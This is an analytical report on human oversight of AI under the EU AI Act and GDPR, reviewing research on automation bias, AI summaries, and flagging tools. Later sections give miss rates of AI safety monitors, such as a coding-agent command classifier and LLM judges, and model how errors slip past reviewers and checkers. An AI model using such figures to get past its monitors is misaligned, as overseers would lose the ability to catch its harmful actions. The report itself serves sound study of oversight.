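The employer with 1,000 applications illustrates both problems. The provider can put a warning on the screen and a chapter in the manual, but the employer decides that Ana has two working days and that she sees a summary instead of the CV. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, although "training" and "support" are broad enough to cover it. Suppose Ana approves a run of wrong scores and an authority investigates. It would have to find out whether the provider failed to make her aware of the bias, or whether she knew about it but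 had no time to act. In the second case, the provider may have done everything that Article 14(4)(b) requires, and the authority would have to base its case against the employer on the vaguer wording of Article 26(2).

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the state of research on automation bias and on how people interact with AI. These are European technical standards, and anyone who follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The proposal would make the duty less vague, because providers would have to use measures supported by evidence. It would help most if the standard also covered workload and the order in which reviewers see information, both of which experiments can test and employers can change. European standards bodies are already drafting a standard that covers human oversight.

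Article 4 of the Act, as amended in July 2026, already applies to the summariser, whether or not it is high-risk. It requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it. The duty is weak, because they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. Still, an employer that gives Ana a summariser and tells her nothing about what it tends to leave out would have trouble showing that it had taken any such measures.

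### Inside the decision, or able to correct it

Baum and Laux use their distinction between gates and switches to explain how the AI Act differs from data protection law. Read naturally, Article 22 of the GDPR requires a gate, because a human must be part of the process that produces the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch, meaning someone who stands outside that process and can correct it. In their view, this overseer need not take part in every decision, but must be able to intervene well enough to reduce the risks from AI substantially.

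They conclude that well-run oversight under Article 14, where a person can step in or stop the system, may protect people better than the human approval of each decision that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand. A reviewer who merely clicks "approve" 1,000 times provides that approval but protects nobody. An analyst who approves no decisions but finds the six-point penalty for foreign degrees and has the model fixed helps every applicant the penalty affected.

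The contrast they draw is less sharp in practice. They base it on the wording of Article 22, which the data protection authorities and the Amsterdam court have already read as requiring more than a token gesture. The recruiter who just clicks would therefore probably fail under Article 22 as well.

Article 14 covers more than switches. Its double check for biometric identification is a gate by Baum and Laux's test, since the deployer may not act until two people have confirmed the match. Article 14(4)(b) singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions they are to make, so the lawmakers evidently expected that the person who decides would often also oversee the system. This double role, which worries Baum and Laux, will probably be the normal case in hiring.

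The distinction still matters, because the two laws can lead to opposite conclusions about the same use of an oversight aid. One example is the employer who sends a recruiter only the 80 flagged applications and lets the other 920 through. Under data protection law, those 920 have had no meaningful human involvement. Article 14 doesn't require a person to look at each application, so the arrangement could comply if the flagging tool is good and someone can reach the other 920 in time. Ruth has the opposite problem, because she takes a real part in every decision but can't detect the anomalies that matter most unless somebody gives her figures across applicants.

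The AI Act leaves data protection law intact, and the July amendments repeat this, so employers will have to comply with both. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a hiring process will need people who can oversee the model as a whole. It will also need a human who takes a real part in the individual decisions, unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies. Tools that help with one of these tasks may not help with the other.

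Baum and Laux also distinguish human control by its timing. A person can correct a system while it runs, review its decisions afterwards and adjust it for the future, or set limits for it in advance. Oversight aids make the last two much more powerful, since software can search a month of decisions or enforce a limit on every one. But Article 14(4)(d) requires that people be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". A weekly audit of patterns can't do that for an applicant who has already been rejected. At least some overseers need to be able to override individual outputs, ideally before applicants are notified.

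### When the oversight aid is itself high-risk

The gap in point (b) would close if the summariser were high-risk too. Article 14 would then apply to it directly, and its provider would have to enable Ana to understand its limitations and stay aware that she might over-rely on it. This need not create an infinite regress, in which every aid needs an overseer and every overseer needs another aid, because the same person can oversee both systems.

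Annex III covers AI for recruitment and selection, "in particular" to analyse and filter applications and to evaluate candidates. A summariser for recruiters analyses applications, so the starting point is that it belongs on the list. The European Commission's text of *Article 6* then offers four ways out for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the decision:

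- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

None of them is available to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on one must document its reasoning and register the system. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules.

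**Summaries and recommendations.** The last exception, for preparatory tasks, is the most natural fit for a summariser. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission reads all four exceptions narrowly and limits preparatory tasks to work that comes before the actual assessment and has very little effect on it, such as indexing, searching or linking documents. An aid may point an official to the relevant law and guidance. It is no longer preparatory once it produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case, so an aid that outputs "Reject: no relevant experience" plainly does not qualify.

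A plain summary is harder to classify. Among the draft's recruitment examples, the closest exempt tool extracts and organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the exemption for preparatory tasks. Software that displays an "unaltered employment history" may not be on the list of high-risk uses. But a tool is high-risk if it produces a competence profile that affects who makes the shortlist, and in an example about visa files, the tool is exempt only if it does not hide documents or label them more or less useful.

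A half-page summary of a ten-page application must leave out most of it, and each omission reflects a judgment about what is useful. The summary that leaves out the applicant's certificate could decide the case even though it contains no recommendation. By the draft's reasoning, a provider could probably defend a fixed table of dates, employers and degrees with links to the originals, but would struggle to defend a free-form summary of what matters about an applicant.

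The exclusion for profiling supports the same conclusion. A list of job titles does not evaluate anyone's personal characteristics, but a description such as "Strong technical background, limited leadership experience" very likely does, and in that case the provider can't use any of the four exceptions.

The third exception fits the employer's flagging tool poorly, even though it seems written for tools that pick out doubtful cases. It applies when a human has already completed an assessment and the software compares it with earlier decisions. The recital gives the example of a system that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. The employer's tool instead checks another AI's scores before any human has assessed anything.

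The employer could reverse the order, so that Ruth reads the applications and decides, and the software then points out where her decisions depart from earlier ones. To stay within the exception as the Commission drafts it, the tool would have to provide information about each discrepancy as well as flagging it, and it couldn't propose a new outcome. Whoever follows up would have to consider everything that went into the first assessment. The tool also couldn't evaluate Ruth. In another of the draft's examples, software evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while looking for deviations in hiring decisions. This counts as profiling the recruiters, so the exception doesn't apply.

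The second exception also favours tools used after the human has formed a view. It can cover software that flags errors or contradictions in finished human work, or links conclusions to the evidence for them, as long as the software does not arrive at a substantially different result. A critic tool that shows Ruth that her reasons for a rejection contradict page two of the CV could qualify. The same tool would be much less likely to qualify if it showed Ana its objections to a score before she had formed a view. The draft therefore makes it easier, perhaps unintentionally, for aids to qualify if they check a human's judgement than if they help to form it.

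Many employers will buy the scoring model, the summariser and the flagging tool together. The Commission proposes to treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. No component could then claim an exception on its own. A preparatory tool would stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not influence the individual case. In the recruiter's workflow, the summary and the score appear on one screen and she uses both to decide, so the summariser is unlikely to be exempt.

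An employer might instead use a general-purpose chatbot to summarise CVs. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission warns that a provider who markets a system for all kinds of uses, without consistently excluding high-risk ones, may be providing a high-risk system. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the provider does exclude hiring and the employer still uses the chatbot for it, the employer may have changed the system's intended purpose. If so, the employer would take on the provider's duties, including making sure that people can effectively oversee a system it did not build.

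This guidance is provisional. The Act required the Commission to issue its guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. A consultation ran until 23 July, and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the date for adoption. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final text won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

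### AI-written text: a human review rule that already applies

The same question about assisted review arises under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendments did not postpone it, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains for the Act's transparency duties in general. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for it.

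A local news site might publish 60 AI-written reports on council meetings every day. Another AI tool compares each report with the official minutes and highlights any sentence it can't match. The editor reads and corrects only the highlighted sentences, then publishes every report without an AI label, so a report with no highlights is published without any human having read it.

That report can hardly be called "reviewed" by a human, since reviewing a text normally involves reading it. The publisher could more plausibly claim the alternative, "editorial control", because the editor chooses the topics, sets the rules for the checking tool and decides what goes online. Many editors do roughly the same with articles by human reporters, but those reporters have at least read their own articles. If editorial control could exist without anyone reading the text, a publisher could automate nearly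 all of its work and never have to label any text as AI-generated.

The wording is also looser than in Articles 14 and 26, because it does not require the reviewer to have competence, training or authority, and a company can hold the editorial responsibility. However, a regulator could reasonably be strict with publishers, because a publisher who fails the test can simply add the label, while a rejected job applicant has no such easy substitute for a proper review. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Commission has published guidelines on these transparency duties and that its AI Office has developed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. A careful publisher would record who read each unlabelled text and what they changed, but the editor would have nothing to record for the reports without highlights.

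## AI summaries and recommendations: what they do to a reviewer's judgement

The law leaves open how much of the reading a reviewer may delegate to AI, but researchers have tested how such help affects people's judgement. In some trials, people with AI advice did better on average than people without it. Several experiments also found that people became worse at judging the cases the AI got wrong, which are where a human check matters most.

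### How a summary or recommendation changes a review

A summary can leave out the main point. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026), language models summarised videos of a car hitting a pedestrian, and most of the summaries omitted the most central event. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of 20 summaries left out the collision, although nothing else happens in the 25-second clip. Ana, the recruiter who reads only the score and the half-page summary, faces the same risk. If her summary omits the applicant's certificate, nothing on her screen shows that anything is missing.

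The researchers also showed people the accident and later gave them an AI summary of it, either accurate or misleading. According to a Russian news report, Khusainov's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), 83.6 per cent of those who read an accurate summary got the key detail right, against 44.8 per cent of those who read a misleading one. So even though Ruth opens every file, she could still go wrong if she reads the summary afterwards and writes her reasons from it.

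A reviewer who sees a recommendation before forming her own view may ask only whether she has a reason to reject it, which is easier than working out what she would have decided without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. These figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic, where tools may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

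People also follow AI advice when no answer is clearly right. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to keep or drop a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip set which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. A rate of 50 per cent would mean the agent had no influence. When the researchers later asked participants to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

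That result makes it harder to use written reasons as proof of human judgement. Ana could write a sensible paragraph on why she rejected an applicant, and believe it, even if she had taken the whole argument from the tool.

Advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could decline to answer difficult questions. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones helped, though people with the advice still declined far less than those without AI. For a reviewer, "I can't tell from this, I need the file"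 is often the correct response, and a fluent half-page summary makes that response less likely.

Finally, reviewers may rely on the summary instead of reading the file. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In a pilot, officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average (*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, Home Office, 2025). Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the record. This is a little too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster. But the summaries had no references to the transcript, so they could not help officials find a passage, and knowing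 the outline is unlikely to account for all 23 minutes.

The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions, but this is not very reassuring, because specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Officials therefore could not over-rely on those summaries. No official in the follow-up interviews felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but this is not very reassuring either, because the coin-flip trial of analysts shows that people may notice little about where their views came from.

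The ministry extended the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. From then until July, its specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by the campaign group Open Rights Group. Illingworth reports that the specialists failed 45 of the 203 summaries they checked. They score whether a summary left out the most important facts of the interview, but a poor score on that point can't make it fail.

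Some evidence points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where researchers did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The notes covered history-taking and physical examination, which suggests that these physicians could get facts directly from the patient, whereas Ana has no independent source of facts unless she opens the file.

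### How researchers measure over-reliance

Agreement with the AI does not alone prove reliance on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes two better measures, both of which start from a judgement the reviewer makes without the AI. The switch fraction is how often reviewers drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer, as a share of the distance between it and their first answer. If a reviewer first gives an applicant 60, the AI gives 30 and the reviewer settles on 40, the reviewer has moved 20 of the 30 points, a weight of about 0.67.

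These measures show that the AI influenced reviewers, but the influence may be good. The accuracy of final decisions is no better a measure of over-reliance, although 16 of the studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used it. A tool can make reviewers more accurate on easy cases and less accurate on hard ones without changing their average accuracy.

The cleaner method is to give the same items to people with and without the AI, and to split the results by whether the AI was right. Researchers need a reliable answer for each item to do this. On the items that the AI got wrong, the amount by which assisted people do worse than unassisted people is the loss from over-reliance. On the items it got right, the amount by which they do better is the gain from good advice. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the items, then:

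change in overall accuracy = *a* × gain − (1 − *a*) × loss

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) shows why it matters to separate the questions an assisting model gets right from those it gets wrong. Committees of people judged AI outputs, for example on whether a statement was factual or a plan unsafe, with or without help from another model. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports that the study involved 416 people and 35,613 judgements. When the help was a ranked list of candidates, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. But it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the questions the model got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right.

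With a gain of 7.3 points and a loss of 16.1, this kind of help raises overall accuracy only if the model is right on more than about 69 per cent of the questions. A stronger model would easily exceed that threshold, and the average would then look good even if people still missed four in five of its mistakes. The researchers warn that they compared conditions without establishing that the help caused the difference, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but their breakdown still shows that overall accuracy can hide how often people miss the model's mistakes.

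The method works poorly for decisions with no known right answer, including many in hiring. An employer can check whether Ana noticed a certificate more easily than whether she should have invited the applicant. The coin-flip design is more useful for such decisions because it shows how much of the decision was the reviewer's own, although it can't show whether the reviewer deferred too much.

### Trained physicians and wrong advice

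Training people about AI does not seem to fully protect them from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

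Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those offered partly wrong advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not lower scores in the three unaltered cases, the unadjusted gap in the three cases with errors was about 23 points. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

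Zwaan and colleagues replied that this is the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. Their objection is reasonable because the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group received correct advice, which presumably raised some scores. The 14-point difference may therefore combine the harm from bad advice with the missing benefit of good advice, and only the harm counts as over-reliance.

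An earlier trial in Pakistan suggests how much this could matter. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent, against 42.6 per cent for those with conventional resources only. In the later trial, physicians given wrong advice scored roughly 62 per cent on the three altered cases, assuming they matched the other group on the rest. If unaided physicians would have scored about 43 per cent on those cases too, flawed advice was better than none, perhaps because a recommendation with a wrong diagnosis can still contain useful findings. The two trials may have used different cases, so this is only a possibility, but the published comparison doesn't rule it out.

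The best reply on behalf of Qazi and colleagues is in their trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, which says the planted errors were subtle but "should be identifiable by trained doctors". If so, many of the physicians who accepted them would have done better alone. But that was the researchers' expectation when they designed the trial, which had no unassisted group to test it.

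A reviewer who passes on a wrong recommendation has failed to catch it, whatever she would have done without the tool, so the label matters less for a legal duty of oversight than for an organisation's choice of remedy. Hiding the recommendation until she has formed a view might help a reviewer who would have been right alone, but one who would have been wrong anyway needs better evidence or more expertise. The earlier trial also points to the opposite mistake. The language model alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points, so they would have done better to follow it more often.

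Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red-to-green traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the outputs of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

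The traffic light is also an oversight aid, and planted errors are a rather favourable test of it. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistake. When a misleading case causes a model to err, other models may well err too, and the physician would then be reassured about a wrong answer.

Making people think before they see the AI's help has so far done less to improve the detection of errors. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compared a standard chatbot with one that people could use only after engaging with the task themselves. The 398 participants found similar numbers of flawed passages in all conditions. Once they had spotted a flawed passage, those who had to engage first were better at identifying what was wrong with it (90.4 per cent against 78.1 per cent). This helps a reviewer who has to give reasons, but it doesn't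 help an applicant if the reviewer fails to notice that the applicant's score is wrong.

### Law students with a cited assistant

The strongest evidence that assisted legal review can beat unaided review comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each such request from a debt collector, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against a file of about 55 pages. Unaided review, at least at that speed, set a low baseline. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, 10 per cent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 per cent needed corrections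 before judgment was granted.

Their tool, the Default Assistant, checks one part of a requirement at a time. It searches the file for relevant pages, has a language model (GPT-4.1) extract quotes and tables relevant to the question, and discards any quote it can't find in the original. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can open the page with the passage highlighted, and she makes the decision.

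The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case, and each group produced 204 case evaluations. The researchers treated the majority view of three trained annotators, who had studied each case independently, as the correct answer. On the average requirement, assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative improvement of 6 per cent) and 12.8 seconds faster (26 per cent).

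To compare people and AI, Worledge and colleagues calculate an amplification multiplier for each requirement:

amplification = (assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) ÷ |AI accuracy − unassisted accuracy|

The AI alone was more accurate than the unassisted students on every requirement, so a multiplier of 1 means the assisted students matched the AI, and a multiplier above 1 means they beat it.

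| What the reviewer had to check | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim was in time | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Debtor's address | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.88 |
| Who has owned the debt | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 3.00 |
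| Valid sworn declaration | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| Amount requested does not exceed the original claim | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

On six of the seven requirements, the assisted students did better than either the unassisted students or the AI alone, though the researchers did not show that the advantage over the AI was statistically significant. The multiplier is easy to misread because it becomes large when the AI is barely better than the unassisted students. The 3.00 divides a gain of about three points by a gap of about one, or roughly six evaluations by two. None of the cases had a defect on that requirement, so the figure does not measure how well the students caught defects.

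The 0.17 is misleading in the other direction. Unassisted students caught 11 of the 18 defects on that requirement (61 per cent), and assisted students caught 17 (94 per cent). Accuracy hardly changed because the assisted students also wrongly rejected about five more valid requests. A debtor would probably regard this as the best result in the table, although the researchers caution that it comes down to differences over one or two cases. Of the 11 most serious defects, which should stop a judgment entirely, assisted students caught nine and unassisted students caught eight.

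Worledge and colleagues found some over-reliance. For most requirements, there were a few cases in which an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation and an unassisted student had judged the same requirement correctly. But the assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses from wrong ones.

That result is much better than the one in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where assisted committees correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions that the model got wrong. The law students' recommendations were easier to check because each came with a passage that they could compare with the claim in a few seconds. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can find it. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law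 students, in which using AI to highlight legal complaints cut the time taken by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

It is less clear how the assistant would perform in court. The students had up to ten minutes per case, an explicit checklist and a single four-hour session. A court attorney who has seen 300 correct recommendations might stop opening the citations, and the trial was too short to show whether this happens. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should be more informative.

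### When the human and the AI miss the same errors

Organisations often defend AI-assisted review by pointing out that an error must get past two checkers. How much protection this adds depends on whether the two miss different errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the scoring model gives 100 applicants a wrong score, an AI checker misses 20 per cent of these errors, and a recruiter working alone misses 30 per cent. Suppose also that she corrects every error the checker points out.

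If her mistakes are independent of the checker's, she misses 30 per cent of the 20 errors it missed:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, so 6 of the 100 wrong scores get through.

But she may trust a file more when the checker has raised no objection, and the errors it misses may be hard for anyone to see. If she misses 80 per cent of them:

0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so 16 get through.

The pair still does better than the recruiter alone, who would let 30 errors through, and better than the checker alone, which would let 20 through. But the recruiter now contributes less, catching four of the errors the checker missed instead of 14. With a weaker tool, the arrangement can be worse than having no tool. If the checker missed 40 per cent of errors and she still missed 80 per cent of those, 32 would get through.

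The assumed 80 per cent is plausible. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, committees with the ranked list got 79.4 per cent of the questions the model got wrong wrong too. Without help, they got 63.3 per cent of those questions wrong, compared with 37.5 per cent of all questions. So people and the model already tended to fail on the same questions, and the assistance increased the overlap.

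Adding more AI checkers may not solve this. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested language models that check the work of clinical AI agents for errors. Combining six of them raised the score for telling faulty actions from correct ones by only 0.04, from 0.81 to 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. An employer that wants a real second check would do better to give the recruiter information the checker did not have, or to have her judge some files before she sees the checker's result.

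### What this means for a duty to weigh the relevant data

Under the ICO's draft guidance, the human should take into account the relevant data behind the decision. An employer can't use a recruiter's written reasons to prove that she did this, since the analysts in the coin-flip trial gave reasons too. Asking her whether the tool influenced her is no better. A record of which original documents she opened is more useful, though still incomplete.

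An instruction to read all the evidence is also weak if officials can manage their workload only by not doing so. Alex Norris (2026), then the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum: Artificial Intelligence* that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim and that the summary is only an aid. If officials follow that rule, the summary's omissions should do limited harm. But the more of the 23 minutes saved comes from reading less of the transcript, the less they are following it. Three barristers raised a similar concern in an opinion for Open Rights Group. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they see "a significant risk" that officials who rely on summaries instead of the underlying evidence will overlook relevant considerations, and they argue that such officials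 may not have properly taken material evidence into account.

Even when a tool requires human approval, users can believe that checking its output is unnecessary. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had tried a research tool with compulsory human checkpoints, and 35 per cent reported high trust in its summaries without additional checking. The survey recorded their attitudes after about 15 minutes of use and did not measure whether they checked the summaries.

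The reviewer need not read every page without help. The Los Angeles attorneys have four minutes for 55 pages, and banning the assistant would probably leave them weighing less of the relevant data. The law students with cited passages got more of the facts right than the students without them. A reviewer who checks those passages has looked at the original evidence, even though software found it.

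This works well for debt cases because the law lists what the reviewer has to find. If the assistant misses a payment date, it marks the requirement "Not Satisfied", which gives the reviewer a reason to check. A free-form summary wouldn't flag the omission. An employer could get some of the same benefit by listing the qualifications a job requires, having the tool quote the passage that supports each one, and requiring Ana to open the file whenever the tool finds nothing. She would then have a good chance of finding the missing certificate. But she would still miss the sentence in the cover letter explaining that illness caused the gap, because the list didn't include it.

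## Flagging tools and monitors: when AI chooses what the human sees

A reviewer who works from summaries or cited passages still sees every case, but one who relies on a flagging tool never sees most of them. The tool scores each decision by the primary system on how likely it is to be wrong, or how much harm it could do. Decisions that score above a threshold go into a queue for the reviewer. The rest take effect without her seeing them, however carefully she reads the queue.

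The tool's detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both rates, so an organisation has to choose between missing more errors and sending its reviewer more correct decisions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false-alarm and miss rates for a real tool. Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer, and in "auto mode" a classifier checks the riskier commands before they run. A fast, deliberately cautious filter stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding a slower check of whatever the filter had stopped cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 per cent. That last figure comes from only 52 real cases, so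 the true miss rate could easily be 10 or 25 per cent.

### What flagging gains and what it leaves unseen

Suppose 100 of the employer's 1,000 hiring decisions are wrong, and somebody could establish afterwards which ones. A flagging tool picks out 80 of the wrong decisions and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so its detection rate is 80 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. The queue holds 170 files. In two working days, a recruiter can give each of them more than five minutes, and suppose she catches 70 per cent of the errors among them:

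100 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 56 errors corrected

Of the 44 errors that remain, the reviewer overlooked 24, and the tool never showed her the other 20. Without the tool, she would have just under a minute for each of the 1,000 files. Suppose she catches 40 errors at that pace.

| | Recruiter reads the flagged queue | Recruiter hurries through everything |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions she sees | 170 | 1,000 |
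| Errors corrected | 56 | 40 |
| Errors left | 44 | 60 |
| Decisions no human has seen | 830 | 0 |

These figures are assumptions, and they leave out any correct decisions she might wrongly change. Flagging corrects more errors only if the detection rate multiplied by her catch rate in the queue is higher than her catch rate when she reads everything. In this example, the product is 0.56, compared with 0.40 when she reads everything. If the detection rate were 50 per cent, the product would be 0.35, and the employer would correct more errors without the tool.

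A more sensitive tool can also lead to fewer corrected errors. If the employer lowers the threshold, the tool might flag 96 of the wrong decisions and 404 of the correct ones. The recruiter would then have 500 files and less than two minutes for each. If her catch rate drops to 50 per cent, she corrects 48 errors, eight fewer than before, although the tool flagged 16 more.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Each action has a risk score from 0 to 100, and the tool sends it to a human if the score reaches the threshold. If the human were perfect, and the worst kind of miss cost 50 times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest policy would be to send her almost everything. Turan then assumed that she gets tired. She catches every dangerous action for her first *C* reviews, and after that her reliability *r* falls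 with the number of reviews *n*:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With *C* = 25, she catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and only 20 per cent after 65. When the tool sends her every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42 per cent when it sends her 64 per cent of the actions. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption about tiredness and is not a finding about real people. But an employer who sets the threshold by looking only at the tool's error rates will send too many cases if its reviewers tire in a similar way.

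Detection rates also depend on who decides what counts as an error. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. It labelled 45 of them safe as the most cautious reviewer and 87 as the most relaxed. Two recruiters could disagree just as widely about which rejections were wrong, and a supplier's claim of 80 per cent detection would then mean something different to each.

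The two legal tests give different results here, as they did for the employer who sent a recruiter only 80 flagged files. The queue does more to reduce risk, which is the aim of Article 14 of the AI Act, but it leaves 830 decisions without the human involvement that data protection law requires, and spot checks would not supply it. The hurried recruiter might also fail the data protection test, but she could at least argue that she was involved in the decision on every applicant.

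Flagging also changes how well each applicant is protected. If the hurried recruiter is equally likely to catch any error, each wrongly treated applicant has a 40 per cent chance that she corrects it. With the tool, that chance rises to 70 per cent for 80 of them and falls to zero for the other 20. This matters more if the 20 are not a random selection. They could be mostly people with foreign degrees, whose files the tool doesn't flag because it was trained on the same data as the scoring model.

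### The ICO's recruitment study

A tool that scores candidates can end up determining which ones reviewers look at, even if nobody designed it to. For its recruitment study, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and most thought their tools only supported decisions. They generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who advanced. The ICO disagreed that the tools only supported decisions, because the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when applications piled up. It also frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

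In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager uses a tool that marks each job candidate red, amber or green and also shows her the candidate's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may review some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them with a click. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated. Her training and access to the relevant material don't help the employer if she didn't review that material.

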